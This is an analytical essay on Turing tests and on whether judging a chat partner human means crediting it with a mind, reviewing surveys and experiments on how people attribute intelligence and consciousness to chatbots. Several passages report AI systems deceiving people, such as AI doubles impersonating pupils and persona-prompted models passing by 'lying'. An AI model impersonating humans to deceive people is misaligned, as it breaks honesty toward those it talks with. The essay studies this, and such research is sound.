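In *Detecting AI Impostors* (Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues, 2026), middle-school pupils at a summer camp played a game in which this kind of knowledge was useful. Each pupil had an AI double, run by GPT-4o-mini, that claimed to be them and imitated their writing. Pupils and doubles chatted under code names in 100-second rounds, and after each round the pupils voted on whom to remove as an AI.

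The pupils cast 79% of their votes for an AI on the first day and 87% on the second, although the researchers had given the doubles more personal information in between. The increase could be due to chance (p = 0.10). The percentages also overstate the pupils' skill at detection. In a game with three pupils and three doubles, a pupil voting at random among the other five players would start with a 60% chance of picking an AI. Each pupil could also easily spot their own double, because it was the player claiming to be them.

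The pupils' messages changed more clearly than their accuracy. Messages that relied on information the AI lacked rose from 3% to 15% of the total. One pupil asked what colour the wall was, and another asked for a full last name. Random or irrelevant messages fell from 38% to 9%. In interviews, the pupils described relying less on language cues and more on the AI's limitations. A screen at the end of each game showed who had been human, so the pupils could learn which methods worked.

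Some of this knowledge came from being in the same room rather than from friendship. Some pupils said they hadn't known anyone they were playing with, but even a stranger in the room can see the colour of the wall. A question about it wouldn't help a judge in another building.

One pupil noticed that the doubles kept announcing the hobbies and favourite things on their information sheets, which friends have no reason to mention because they already know them. In Grice's terms, the doubles broke the maxim of Quantity by giving too much information. A personal detail can therefore count against a speaker if the judge already knows it.

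Style still misled some of the pupils, who voted out classmates for using correct spelling and grammar because, as one put it, "Kids don't use grammar when typing." Message length was a stylistic cue that did work. The pupils' messages averaged about 9 characters and the doubles' about 34, so short messages suggested a human, as they had in the Turing test transcripts that Hasan, Zhao and Hoque analysed.

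## Does judging a partner to be human mean crediting it with a mind?

The summer-camp pupils voted on which players were AIs, and judges in most of the other experiments also had to say whether a partner was human. Whether the partner could think or feel is a separate question, though people often conclude that a machine can do so when it passes a Turing test. A person can make at least four separate judgments about a partner: that it is human, that it behaves like a human, that it is intelligent, and that it is conscious.

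*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), which reports a survey of American adults and AI researchers, defines consciousness as the capacity for subjective experience. Sentience is narrower, since it requires experiences that feel good or bad.

### Four judgments that can come apart

Here is what a judge would probably conclude in four cases. These are illustrations, not survey results:

| Case | Human? | Behaves like one? | Intelligent? | Conscious? |
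|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant chatbot, known to be a machine | no | partly | yes | doubtful |
| Dull person, taken for a machine | no | no | no | probably not |
| Machine, taken for a person | yes | yes | about average | yes |
| Person pretending to be a machine, but found out | yes | no | yes | yes |

The last case, which happened in the 2023 public test, separates being human from behaving like one.

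A chatbot can be intelligent without being human. Signs of intelligence can even count against a partner's humanity. One judge took Cynthia Clay, a human participant, for a computer because she knew so much about Shakespeare. GPT-4o's poor results without a persona showed that intelligence also differs from humanlike behaviour.

People who think they are talking to a human will almost never doubt that their partner has experiences, but people who know they are talking to a machine may still wonder whether it does. Intelligence and humanlike behaviour are neither necessary nor sufficient for people to attribute consciousness. Most dog owners believe their dog feels pain, though it can't do algebra or hold a conversation. A chatbot can do both, and its user may still believe it feels nothing.

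A dull person has a mind even if the judge mistakes them for a machine. *AI models as consciousness attributors* distinguishes the ontological question of whether a system is conscious from the attributional question of whether, and why, people think it is. A Turing test verdict can only be evidence about what people think.

### Two routes from a conversation to a mind

A judge who decides that a machine is human, perhaps because of a typing error, may then assume that it thinks and feels because humans do. A machine's behaviour can also suggest a mind directly, even to someone who knows that it is a machine.

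Both routes appear in a standard formula for combining probabilities:

P(mind) = P(human) × P(mind | human) + P(machine) × P(mind | machine)

Suppose a judge is 73% sure that a witness is human, the average confidence of judges who called GPT-4 human in the 2024 study. The judge is certain that people have minds and gives a machine like GPT-4 a 5% chance (an invented figure) of having one. For this judge, the probability that the witness has a mind is 0.73 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.05, or about 74%. If the researchers reveal that the witness is a machine, that probability drops to 5%.

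Another judge might find the conversation so impressive that they would give even a machine a 30% chance of having a mind. This judge starts at about 81% and drops to 30% on learning that the witness is a machine. The two judges' estimates are similar before they learn this, and only their later estimates show how much the behaviour itself persuaded each of them. Jones and Bergen recorded verdicts, confidence and reasons, but those can't show how much of a mind a judge credited to a witness, or whether the judge would still have credited it with any after learning the truth.

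Two stories about early chatbots each suggest a different route. Rose-Ann San Martino's sadness on learning that the whimsical program wasn't a person fits the indirect route, because the discovery changed how she felt about it. Weizenbaum's secretary already knew that ELIZA was a program, so if she credited it with a mind, she did so directly. Her wish for privacy is weak evidence that she did, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary.

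A clearer case is the Google engineer who claimed in 2022 that LaMDA, the company's conversational system, was sentient, although he knew it was not human. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* traces his belief to LaMDA's apparent ability to discuss emotions, morality and self-awareness. It also cites research in which people credited a system with more experience when it used phrases such as "I might be wrong", wrote emotionally or referred to its own past. Some of these are socio-emotional cues that could also persuade a judge that a partner is human, so a single remark can encourage both judgements.

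*The Embodied Hijack*, a 2026 paper, cites evidence that people continue to perceive minds in systems after being told that they are artificial. It also cites a review which found that users ascribe beliefs and goals to systems while acknowledging that the systems have none. Users may just find this a convenient way of talking. Someone can say that a chess program "wants" to trade queens, and predict its next move on that basis, without believing that it wants anything. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) notes that indirect measures, such as how people predict a robot's behaviour, often give different results from asking people outright whether it has a mind.

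### Feeling and thinking as separate dimensions

*Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007) tested the common assumption that people see things as simply having more or less mind. Visitors to a website compared 13 characters two at a time, for a total of 78 pairs. The characters included a baby, an accountant, a frog, a family dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered one topic, such as which character was more capable of feeling pain, and people answered on a five-point scale. The 2,399 completed surveys covered 18 mental capacities and six personal judgments, such as which character people liked more.

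They then averaged the ratings for each character and checked which capacities rose and fell together. The 18 capacities formed two groups. Experience covered 11, including hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and joy. Agency covered the other seven: self-control, morality, memory, recognising emotions, planning, communication and thought.

*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* reports that Kismet was rated low on experience and moderate on agency. The dog was rated high on experience and low on agency, while a typical adult was rated high on both. God was rated high on agency and low on experience.

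The dimensions also correlated with different moral judgments. People thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death (a correlation of 0.82), and they found it more painful to harm characters with more experience (0.85). McCoy and Ullman's raters used the same dimensions to sort the words people chose to prove they were human.

The two dimensions are less separate than they may sound. Gray and colleagues report that experience accounted for 88% of the variation in the ratings and agency for 8%. Those figures must come from before they rotated the factors, a step that makes factors easier to interpret, because the loadings in their supplement imply about 48% each afterwards. A single scale therefore explained most of the differences between characters, and the second dimension was probably needed mainly for unusual ones, such as God and the robot.

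Consciousness loaded almost equally on both dimensions, experience (0.71) and agency (0.69). The survey defined it as being capable of "having experiences and being aware of things", which may have led people to think of both feeling and understanding. Weisman and colleagues argued instead for three factors, which they called body, heart and mind.

The study also provides limited evidence about chatbots. Kismet was the only machine, and people saw a picture and a short description of it instead of interacting with it. The description said that Kismet communicated through gaze, facial expressions, posture and "vocal babbles", so people were not rating a machine that could hold a conversation. And because every rating was a comparison, "moderate" agency is relative to the rest of the group, which included a frog and a fetus.

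### Do people think ChatGPT has experiences?

In mid-2023, Colombatto and Fleming surveyed 300 Americans for *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models* (2024). Participants read a short description of ChatGPT and rated its capacity for conscious experience from 1 (clearly none) to 100 (clearly some). They all knew it was a chatbot, so they could not have credited it with a mind because they thought it was human. A third chose 1, and the other two-thirds allowed at least some possibility of consciousness.

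Two later surveys used the same scale:

| Survey | Participants | Gave a rating above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and Fleming | 300 in the US | 67% |
| Colombatto, Birch and Fleming | 410 in the US | 57% |
| *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* | 1,736 in Poland | 74% |

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) collected the data for the middle row in July and August 2024 and reported them in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*. The preprint *Do People Think ChatGPT Is Conscious?* reports the Polish figure, which comes from a national online survey.

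The percentages overstate how convinced people were. A rating of 2 out of 100 counts as "some possibility", and the median rating in the 2024 survey was 6. So Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* goes too far in reporting that most people believe such models have experiences "just like humans". It is also unclear whether a rating of 20 means a 20% chance of consciousness or a faint form of it.

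Answers to a differently worded question seem more sceptical. *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* reports that people rated the likelihood of a computer ever becoming conscious at 2.28 on average, where 1 meant "not at all" and 3 meant "somewhat". The two results are compatible, since both are low but above the minimum.

Americans in the second survey were more likely to rule out consciousness completely (43%, up from 33%), a difference unlikely to be due to chance. The second survey also included a task in which people received advice from ChatGPT, but this doesn't readily explain the change, because people who did the task first gave slightly higher ratings. Still, two surveys can't establish a trend, and both are over two years old, so they are weak evidence of how people see the much stronger models of late 2026.

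In 2024, participants rated ChatGPT an average of 59 out of 100 on ten capacities related to intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, but only 12 on ten related to experience, such as fear and happiness. The pattern resembles Kismet's, but here the gap was measured on an absolute scale. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that people can credit a system with competence or agency without thinking that it has experiences.

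The difference also showed in people's behaviour. In the advice task, participants chose the more or less populous of two countries, saw advice they believed came from ChatGPT (it actually came from earlier participants), and could then change their answer. People who rated ChatGPT as more intelligent took its advice more often, while those who credited it with more experience took it slightly less often.

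None of this shows that talking to ChatGPT makes people think it is conscious. Frequent users gave higher ratings in the 2023 survey, but that may be because people who already see a mind in ChatGPT enjoy using it more. Colombatto says in the University of Waterloo's announcement that "a conversation alone can lead us to think" that an agent has a mind. Better support for this claim comes from research that Colombatto and colleagues cite, in which people credited language models with more mental capacities after seeing as few as three of their answers. That is the direct route, though the effect on belief in consciousness may be small.

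### Turing's step from the game to thinking

Turing treated success in his game as sufficient for thinking but not necessary, since he accepted that an intelligent machine might play badly. Proudfoot (2024), in *The Turing Test*, an encyclopedia entry, describes three ways to justify the step:

- On the behaviourist view, thinking is nothing more than behaving as if you think.
- On the inductive view, success is evidence that the machine can imitate, or even duplicate, the relevant features of a thinking person's brain.
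- On the response-dependence view, whether something thinks depends partly on how people respond to it.

The inductive view is the easiest to connect with the experiments. How much a pass should count as evidence of thinking depends on how often a machine that can't think would pass. ELIZA, which nobody seriously believes can think, won 23% of its five-minute rounds, so a single win is poor evidence, but a 73% win rate over hundreds of rounds is higher than any ELIZA has achieved.

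Diane Proudfoot, who also worked on the New Zealand experiment with GPT-4-Turbo, defends the response-dependence view. Philosophers often illustrate response-dependent concepts with colour. On one account, a tomato is red if it looks red to normal observers in normal light. The observer's response is therefore part of what "red" means, but someone who sees the tomato as grey in the dark is still wrong.

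Her main evidence is a 1948 report by Turing, whose last section is titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept". Turing writes there that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. The same object could seem intelligent to one person but not to another who had worked out its rules. He then describes an early version of his game, in which a judge plays chess against both a person and a "paper machine", a human following written instructions. In *An Analysis of Turing’s Criterion for ‘Thinking’* (2022), Proudfoot states the resulting criterion as roughly that a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average judge in a real game with no limits on the topic.

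Peter Millican instead reads the 1948 passage as a warning to guard against letting our assumptions colour our judgments of intelligence. Proudfoot replies that this reading doesn't suit the game, which depends on the judge imagining intelligence in the machine. She also rejects Shlomo Danziger's view that a machine is intelligent if society comes to see it that way. Turing thought it absurd to settle the question by opinion poll, and her criterion relies on particular judges under controlled conditions.

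### "Appears intelligent" is not the same as "picked as human"

The recent experiments create a difficulty for Proudfoot's criterion, which concerns whether a machine appears intelligent. Judges in a three-party test only say which witness is human, and their reasons may have little to do with intelligence. Some chose ELIZA, for example, because it was rude.

A judge can indirectly come to believe that a witness thinks, by noticing a typing error, deciding that the witness is a person and assuming that people think. If that counts as appearing intelligent, a typing error has helped to make the machine intelligent. If it doesn't count, the judge has to find something intelligent in the conversation itself, and we can't tell from a verdict of "human" whether that happened.

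Proudfoot could answer that the format filters out bad reasons. She argues that judges' tendency to see minds in machines affects both witnesses equally over many rounds, so it shouldn't favour the machine. This argument addresses general leniency but not cues that one witness shows more than the other, and a persona prompt can give the machine many such cues.

A related dispute concerns machines built to deceive. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) argues that a machine qualifies only if nobody engineered it specifically to pass. It cites a 1951 lecture in which Turing said that arranging a machine's education to produce a planned result would be "a gross form of cheating". By this standard, GPT-4.5 with a persona prompt might not qualify. But the rule is hard to reconcile with Turing's suggestion that a machine should make deliberate mistakes in arithmetic.

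Gonçalves has also objected that Proudfoot's reading would encourage engineers to build machines that simply deceive. Proudfoot replied in 2022 that there was no reason to expect such machines to do better in the game. GPT-4.5's success with a persona is now a reason to expect that, although GPT-3.5's poor results with a similar persona in 2023 suggest that deception isn't enough.

### Could a machine pass without thinking?

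The philosopher Ned Block made the best-known objection in his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. He imagined a machine that answers like an intelligent person but has no intelligence. A test of fixed length allows only a finite number of typed conversations, so programmers could in principle write down every sensible one. The machine would find a stored conversation that matched the exchange so far and print its next line, and all the intelligence would belong to the programmers. Block concluded that whether something is intelligent depends on how it produces its behaviour, not on the behaviour alone.

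Nobody could build this machine. If a conversation had only 200 words, with two sensible choices for each word, there would be 2²⁰⁰ conversations to store, or about 10⁶⁰, more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Proudfoot therefore limits her criterion to machines in the actual world. That protects the test as a practical guide, but it doesn't fully answer Block, whose argument was about what intelligence is. If a machine could behave intelligently without being intelligent, even one nobody could build, then intelligence is not the same thing as intelligent behaviour.

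Hanoch Ben-Yami rejects that conclusion in *Behaviorism and psychologism*. He argues that what matters about Block's machine is its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

Block's example suggests that whether GPT-4.5 can think depends partly on what happens inside the model, which a judge can't see. The example doesn't show that GPT-4.5 can't think, because a language model isn't a lookup table.

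Performance is even weaker evidence of consciousness. *Other Bodies, Other Minds*, a 1991 paper by the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, argues that passing a Turing test cannot guarantee that something has a mind, even if the test covers a robot's physical abilities as well as its language. The machine's success could be explained without assuming that it has a mind.

Turing answered this sort of doubt in 1950 by pointing out that we can't directly check whether other people think either, and that we rely on the "polite convention" that everyone does. But we extend this convention to people partly because they resemble us in ways beyond conversation, including having the same kind of brain. Someone who knows that a partner is a machine doesn't have that reason, and has only its behaviour as evidence that it thinks.

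### A test of humanlikeness

In "Turing Test Considered Harmful" (1995), Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford objected that the Turing test is biased towards one species. According to Gonçalves's summary, they also found it circular, because it aims to measure human conversational competence but defines that competence only as passing the test.

Gonçalves replies that Turing was content to test machines on chess until two critics, the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson and Michael Polanyi, insisted in 1949 that machines would have to master language. That explains why Turing used conversation, but it doesn't make conversation a fairer test. Proudfoot thinks the test's fairness depends on what we mean by thinking. Comparing machines with humans is reasonable if humans set the standard for thinking, as a metal bar in Paris once did for the metre, but far too narrow if insects can think too.

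The experiments lend some support to Hayes and Ford's complaint, because a machine can lose the game by displaying too much knowledge. Ability beyond the human range helps only if the machine can use it to hide that ability.

Jones and Bergen accept much of this. They regard the test as a measure of humanlikeness, with intelligence as only one of the things that make a witness seem human. They suggest that intelligence may have looked like the main obstacle in Turing's day, but that other differences between people and machines matter more now that machines are so capable. In UC San Diego's announcement, Jones calls the test "a game about lying for the models", which implies that passing also shows skill at deception.

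"Humanlikeness" describes the verdicts better than "intelligence" does, provided it means likeness to what judges expect a person to be like. Judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human more often than they picked the real people. It can't literally have been more like a human than those people were, and GPTZero could usually identify the real person from the transcripts. The model was closer to the judges' idea of a person, and that idea may have little to do with whether they thought their partner was clever.

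## Do the findings refute the claim that intelligence drives attributions of mind?

A judge can pick a machine as the human without finding it clever. It is tempting to go further and conclude that intelligence has little to do with why people credit anything with a mind. The argument would go like this:

1. Judges decide who is human mainly by style and personality.
2. Deciding that a partner is human is attributing a mind to it.
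3. Therefore, intelligence does not drive attributions of mind.

Both premises are partly true, but they don't support the conclusion, which is also vaguer than it looks.

### Four versions of the claim

"Intelligence drives attributions of mind" could mean any of the following:

- Perceived intelligence raises attributions, so people credit a system with more of a mind if they think it is more intelligent.
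- Perceived intelligence is necessary, so people never credit a system with a mind if they think it is unintelligent.
- Perceived intelligence is sufficient, so people credit anything they find intelligent with a mind.
- Actual ability produces attributions through other cues. A capable system is better at whatever convinces people, such as joking or describing feelings, even if nobody thinks about how intelligent it is.

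Thinking and planning are mental capacities, so anyone who calls a system intelligent has already credited it with part of a mind. The claim that intelligence drives attributions of mind is therefore close to true by definition for those capacities. It is more informative about feelings and consciousness, so these matter most in deciding whether the findings refute it.

The argument wouldn't refute all four versions even if both premises were true. If judges decide mainly by style, intelligence could still make a smaller difference. And if ability works through other cues, we would expect judges to mention those cues.

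### Do judges really decide by style and personality?

The first premise relies heavily on the reasons judges give. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed evidence that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. People sometimes don't notice what influenced them, or notice it but don't realise it had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain a judgment, they often rely on their theories about what would plausibly cause it.

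A judge might be influenced by a witness's sensible answers, for example, but write "they had a typo" because a typo seems like a sign of a human. People can still be right about a cause when it is obvious, and other psychologists have defended stated reasons as useful data when combined with other measures. But the reasons alone can't establish the premise. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) makes this point about the 2023 public test, where the judges' reasons suggest what caused their verdicts but do not prove it.

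The persona experiments are better evidence that a witness's manner matters, because only the instructions changed. But they don't show what would happen if the witness's ability changed and its manner stayed the same.

Judges may also mention intelligence more when they have had a chance to observe it. In the group chats that Yan and colleagues studied, participants had worked on problems together, and "reasoning" was one of the words that distinguished their comments about teammates they correctly judged to be human.

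A more basic problem is that a judge can't use a quality both witnesses share to choose between them, however much that quality matters. Suppose judges play 1,000 three-party rounds. In 950 of them, both witnesses make sense, and the judge picks the more casual one 70% of the time. In the other 50, one witness talks nonsense, and the judge picks that witness only twice.

If judges explained these decisions perfectly, hardly any would mention whether a witness made sense, because that could decide only 50 rounds. Yet if a witness stopped making sense, their chance of winning would fall from about 50% to 4%. Going from the more casual witness to the less casual one would lower it less, from 70% to 30%. The share of reasons that mention a cue therefore depends on both how often witnesses differ in it and how much judges care about it.

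Language models and people nearly always make sense in a short chat, but ELIZA often doesn't, and judges usually decided it wasn't human. This fits the idea that judges require a minimum level of competence, although ELIZA also differs from people in style.

### Is a verdict of "human" an attribution of mind?

Someone who decides that a witness is human will normally agree that it has a mind, but perhaps only because they assume that all people do. We can therefore learn little from a Turing test about what makes a machine seem conscious to people who know it is a machine.

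The second premise still supports a limited point. A judge who takes a machine for a person will credit it with a mind, at least until told otherwise, and will probably also assume it is about as intelligent as anyone else. In that case the perceived intelligence results from the verdict rather than causing it.

People can react very differently to something that behaves exactly like a person when they know it is a machine. *The Societal Response to Potentially Sentient AI* (Caviola, 2025) describes a study in which participants imagined an hour-long video call in the year 2200 with a new colleague, Emma, whose behaviour, appearance and emotional expression were indistinguishable from a typical human's. They then learnt that Emma was an AI and that experts unanimously agreed she had real feelings.

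Participants still credited Emma with very little inner life, and 70% rated an ant higher. In other versions of the story, Emma had been a colleague for a year, had a robotic body that looked perfectly human, or was a digital copy of a person. Each change raised her ratings only slightly.

Emma would presumably have done well in a Turing test, so this is a wide gap between seeming human and seeming to have a mind. But participants only imagined her, and people who had worked with such a colleague for a year might answer differently. Participants also knew that her designers had set out to replicate human emotions, which gave them a reason to dismiss hers as imitation.

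### What makes a known AI seem conscious?

Researchers can only find out what persuades people directly by telling them that the partner is a machine. *Identifying Features that Shape Perceived Consciousness in Large Language Model-based AI* (Kang, Yun and colleagues, 2025) did this with 123 people in South Korea, using 99 passages from conversations with Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024. Three researchers rated each passage from 1 to 5 on eight features: self-reflection, logical reasoning, empathy, emotion, knowledge, fluency, unexpectedness and distinct opinions.

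The participants then rated how conscious the AI seemed in every passage, also from 1 to 5. Kang and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each participant to predict their 99 ratings from the eight features. The formulas predicted ratings better than chance for 82 of the 123 participants.

Self-reflection was a significant predictor for 39 of these people and emotion for 35, and both mostly raised the ratings. Knowledge was also significant for 39 people, but it mostly made the AI seem less conscious.

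These patterns were far from universal, since 39 people are less than a third of the sample. Fluency, which included humour, metaphors and casual speech, raised ratings in one group of participants and lowered them in another. *AI models as consciousness attributors* emphasises that the same cue can count as evidence for consciousness to one person and against it to another.

The study can't show that any feature caused the ratings, because nobody varied the features independently. Kang and colleagues checked that the features weren't too closely related, but their limit was lenient enough to let seven of the features predict nearly 90% of the variation in the eighth. They also say that the three raters discussed a passage when their scores differed by more than four points, which can't happen on a scale from 1 to 5.

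The result for self-reflection is not very surprising, given that Kang and colleagues defined it as recognising oneself as a distinct entity and reflecting on one's internal states. A passage in which an AI describes its inner life comes close to claiming consciousness, so we would expect such passages to raise the ratings at least somewhat.

Comșa (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, notes that the negative result for knowledge seems to contradict theories that treat competence as a large part of what makes something humanlike. Comșa suggests that the chatbot's intelligence may have been so advanced or alien that it seemed less human. This would resemble the case of Cynthia Clay, the Shakespeare expert, except that these participants already knew they were reading a machine's words. Alternatively, a passage full of facts may leave little room for anything that sounds like an inner life, and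 rough ratings of self-reflection and emotion may not fully correct for that.

Kang and colleagues conclude that intelligence and consciousness are "orthogonal dimensions", or vary independently, in how people evaluate AI. Their data can't establish this. Participants never rated the AI's intelligence, and a display of knowledge isn't the same as intelligence. All 99 passages also came from one model, so its overall ability was the same throughout. If every passage gave the same impression of a clever system, that impression couldn't explain why some passages seemed more conscious than others, just as good sense can't help a judge tell two Turing test witnesses apart if both show it.

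### Perceived intelligence and consciousness together

In a 2024 survey, Colombatto and colleagues asked the same people to rate ChatGPT's consciousness, its capacity for experience and its intelligence. Consciousness ratings rose steeply with ratings of experience (a coefficient of 1.48) and much less with ratings of intelligence (0.16).

These coefficients give the change in the consciousness rating for each extra point on the other scale. They appear to describe someone whose remaining rating is near zero, because the formula also let the effect of each rating depend on the other. For someone with average ratings, the published figures imply roughly these differences:

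| Rating of ChatGPT | One standard deviation higher | Difference in consciousness rating |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 19 points | about 21 points higher |
| Intelligence | 25 points | about 2 points higher |

The link with intelligence is small but probably real. In a Bayesian analysis, the data raised the odds that intelligence belonged in the formula by a factor of about 18.

The comparison favours experience, though. Anyone who says that ChatGPT can be happy has more or less said that it is conscious, so the two ratings are bound to agree. The analysis could also hide part of the effect of intelligence. If people reason that such a clever system probably has feelings too, intelligence would affect consciousness ratings through experience ratings, and a formula that holds experience constant would leave this effect out.

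Experimental evidence suggests that people infer one capacity from another. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (Pauketat, Shank and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which people read about Corion, an imaginary assistant that can do calculations, solve problems and search for information. In one experiment, some people read that Corion acted independently and chose its own goals, while others read that it couldn't. Neither group read anything about sentience, but the first group rated Corion's capacity to sense and feel about 30 points higher out of 100.

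When the description also stated whether Corion had feelings, autonomy made little difference to how people rated its feelings (partial eta squared = 0.02). This statistic compares the variation due to one effect with the variation that the analysis leaves unexplained, on a scale from 0 to 1. People apparently used autonomy to guess at feelings mainly when they had no better information. Intelligence might work in the same way, but the study did not test this. Autonomy and intelligence are different traits, as a pocket calculator shows by being good at sums without having goals of its own.

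In the largest of these experiments, with 1,451 people, describing Corion as sentient had a much bigger effect on how much of a mind people saw in it (0.49) than describing it as autonomous (0.11). But the mind scale included questions about feelings, and the description of a sentient Corion already contained some of the answers.

Seeing feelings in a machine may also make it seem more intelligent. *The Impact of Adaptive Emotional Alignment on Mental State Attribution* (2025) reports an experiment in which one version of the robot NAO made emotional remarks, such as saying it had felt frustrated. People attributed more emotional states to this version. They also attributed more epistemic states to it, which concern knowing and thinking (25.5 on average, against 21.5).

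The evidence is modest. The test had 34 participants, and its statistic corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, not the 0.001 reported in the paper. The emotional version also made more complex judgments and moved its gaze differently. Still, an effect in this direction would produce a link between perceived intelligence and perceived consciousness even if intelligence never led anyone to think a system was conscious.

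### What if humour and tact count as intelligence?

A defender of the claim could object that the argument defines intelligence too narrowly. It takes intelligence to make a good joke, avoid an awkward subject or notice that a stranger is bored, so judges who mention humour or warmth may be responding to intelligence.

If these abilities count as intelligence, the first premise becomes much weaker, because many socio-emotional reasons are then reasons about intelligence. A judge who mentions a witness's typing errors or lowercase letters still isn't citing intelligence, since people of any intelligence make typing errors. Rudeness is similar, as ELIZA's successes show.

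The objection makes the claim less informative by broadening the definition of intelligence. If every behaviour that makes something seem minded counts as intelligent, no experiment could count against the claim. Someone who wants to include humour and tact should therefore say in advance which behaviours they exclude.

Even with a broad definition of intelligence, some of the evidence fits the claim poorly. Kang and colleagues separated empathy, defined as understanding other people's feelings, from the AI's expression of its own feelings. Empathy is the better candidate for social intelligence, but it had no clear overall link with perceived consciousness. Expressing feelings takes little skill, yet it raised the ratings.

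Researchers could avoid some of this dispute by asking judges how intelligent a partner seemed instead of judging this themselves. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "seeming intelligence" for a user's perception, based on an interaction, that a system is intelligent. The same survey found that researchers whose goal was to create intelligent systems were more likely to call current systems intelligent, which is a reason not to rely on researchers' own labels. Judges could rate reasoning and social skill separately, and readers could then decide whether to combine the ratings based on their own definition of intelligence.

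### Which versions survive?

The findings count against the idea that people attribute feelings only to things they perceive as intelligent. Few people think an ant is clever, yet most of Caviola's participants thought an ant had more of an inner life than Emma did. The idea fits this result only if "intelligence" includes abilities as basic as finding food and avoiding danger. But people may demand more from a machine than from an animal, and a chatbot that talked nonsense might never seem conscious to anyone. Nobody has properly tested whether a machine must seem intelligent before people attribute feelings to it.

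Perceived intelligence isn't sufficient for attributions of mind either. In a 2021 survey, before ChatGPT's release, Americans gave AI systems average ratings of 63 out of 100 for thinking analytically and 34 for experiencing emotions (*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2024). Colombatto and colleagues found a wider gap for ChatGPT in 2024.

The findings don't refute the claim that perceived intelligence raises attributions of consciousness, but they support it only weakly. The survey found a small positive link between the two, and we don't know which one influences the other. Kang and colleagues' result for knowledge isn't strong evidence against the claim, because someone can recite facts without seeming intelligent.

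The findings best fit the claim that a model's actual ability affects judgments through other cues. In Turing tests, a model seems to need some ability in order to play its character well. It also needs some ability to write about its inner life in a way that fits the conversation, which ELIZA couldn't do. Extending the Turing test results to judgments of consciousness in this way is plausible, but nobody has shown that more capable models seem more conscious for this reason.

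Convincing emotional language may also influence people less than this account requires. Caviola describes an experiment in which participants could earn more money by "harming" GPT-4. When they did, the model described its pain at length and begged them to stop. Participants' average rating of its capacity to suffer rose only from 9.5 to 15.1 out of 100 over the game, and they tended to regard its expressions of feeling as pretence.

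These cues can also vary independently of ability because developers control what a model says about itself. In March 2026, Google's Gemini 3 Flash answered no when asked "Are you conscious?" and added that it had no feelings or inner life. Comșa thinks such answers very likely reflect how companies train their models. A more capable model could therefore seem less conscious than a weaker one whose developers let it talk freely about its feelings.

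### An experiment that separates competence from style

To test these versions properly, researchers would need to vary competence and social style independently, then ask judges both whether the witness is human and what sort of mind it has.

Each judge could spend ten minutes planning a weekend trip with a witness on a fixed budget. This would show how capable the witness is, which small talk often doesn't. The witness would be a language model in one of four versions:

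| | Sociable style | Flat style |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | keeps to the budget, jokes and mentions feelings | keeps to the budget, states facts |
| Less competent | forgets the budget, jokes and mentions feelings | forgets the budget, states facts |

One program would write the content of each reply, including any mistakes, and another would put it into the right style without changing the facts. *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025) varied a chatbot's manner in a similar way. The chatbot either expressed feelings such as sadness and self-blame or described its errors in a neutral tone, and the researchers controlled this separately from its name, picture and use of emojis.

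Before the main experiment, other people should rate sample conversations for intelligence and warmth. Changing a witness's competence should affect only the intelligence rating, and changing its style should affect only the warmth rating. If the forgetful witness also seems colder, the researchers haven't separated the two qualities yet. The mistakes must also be serious enough for judges to notice, or all the witnesses will seem equally competent.

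Half of the judges would know from the start that the witness was a machine. The other half would know only that it could be a human or a machine, and some of them would talk to real people so that "human" was sometimes the right answer. This second group would give their verdict, rate the witness's capacity for thought, feeling and consciousness, and then repeat the ratings after learning what the witness was. A large drop in the ratings would mean that they had credited the witness with a mind mainly because they thought it was human.

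However, ratings do not always reflect what judges believe. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) points out that people can say a chatbot is conscious without thinking so, or can imply it by saying, for example, "it cares". Judges should therefore also describe the witness in their own words, so that researchers can check whether the descriptions match the ratings.

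The versions of the claim predict different results among judges who know that the witness is a machine:

| Version of the claim | Predicted ratings for feeling and consciousness |
|---|---|
| Perceived intelligence raises attributions | higher for competent witnesses than for less competent ones with the same style |
| Perceived intelligence is necessary | close to zero for less competent witnesses, even sociable ones |
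| Perceived intelligence is sufficient | high for competent witnesses, even flat ones |
| Ability works only through other cues | no effect of competence when style stays the same |

The last prediction needs a further comparison, because "no effect" could also mean that ability doesn't matter at all. The researchers could prompt a strong model and a weak one to be sociable and let each write its own replies. If the strong model received higher ratings, but the difference disappeared when the second program gave both the same style, ability would be affecting the ratings through style.

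Competence could also have opposite effects on the two verdicts. A witness that never loses track of the budget might seem more like a machine to judges who don't know what it is, but more conscious to judges who do. This would be direct evidence that a Turing test verdict can't substitute for an attribution of mind.

With about 800 judges in each half, not counting those who talk to real people, the researchers would have a good chance of detecting an average effect of competence of 5 or 6 points out of 100, if ratings vary as much as they did in Colombatto and colleagues' survey. They would need about four times as many judges to detect whether competence matters 5 or 6 points more in one style than in the other.
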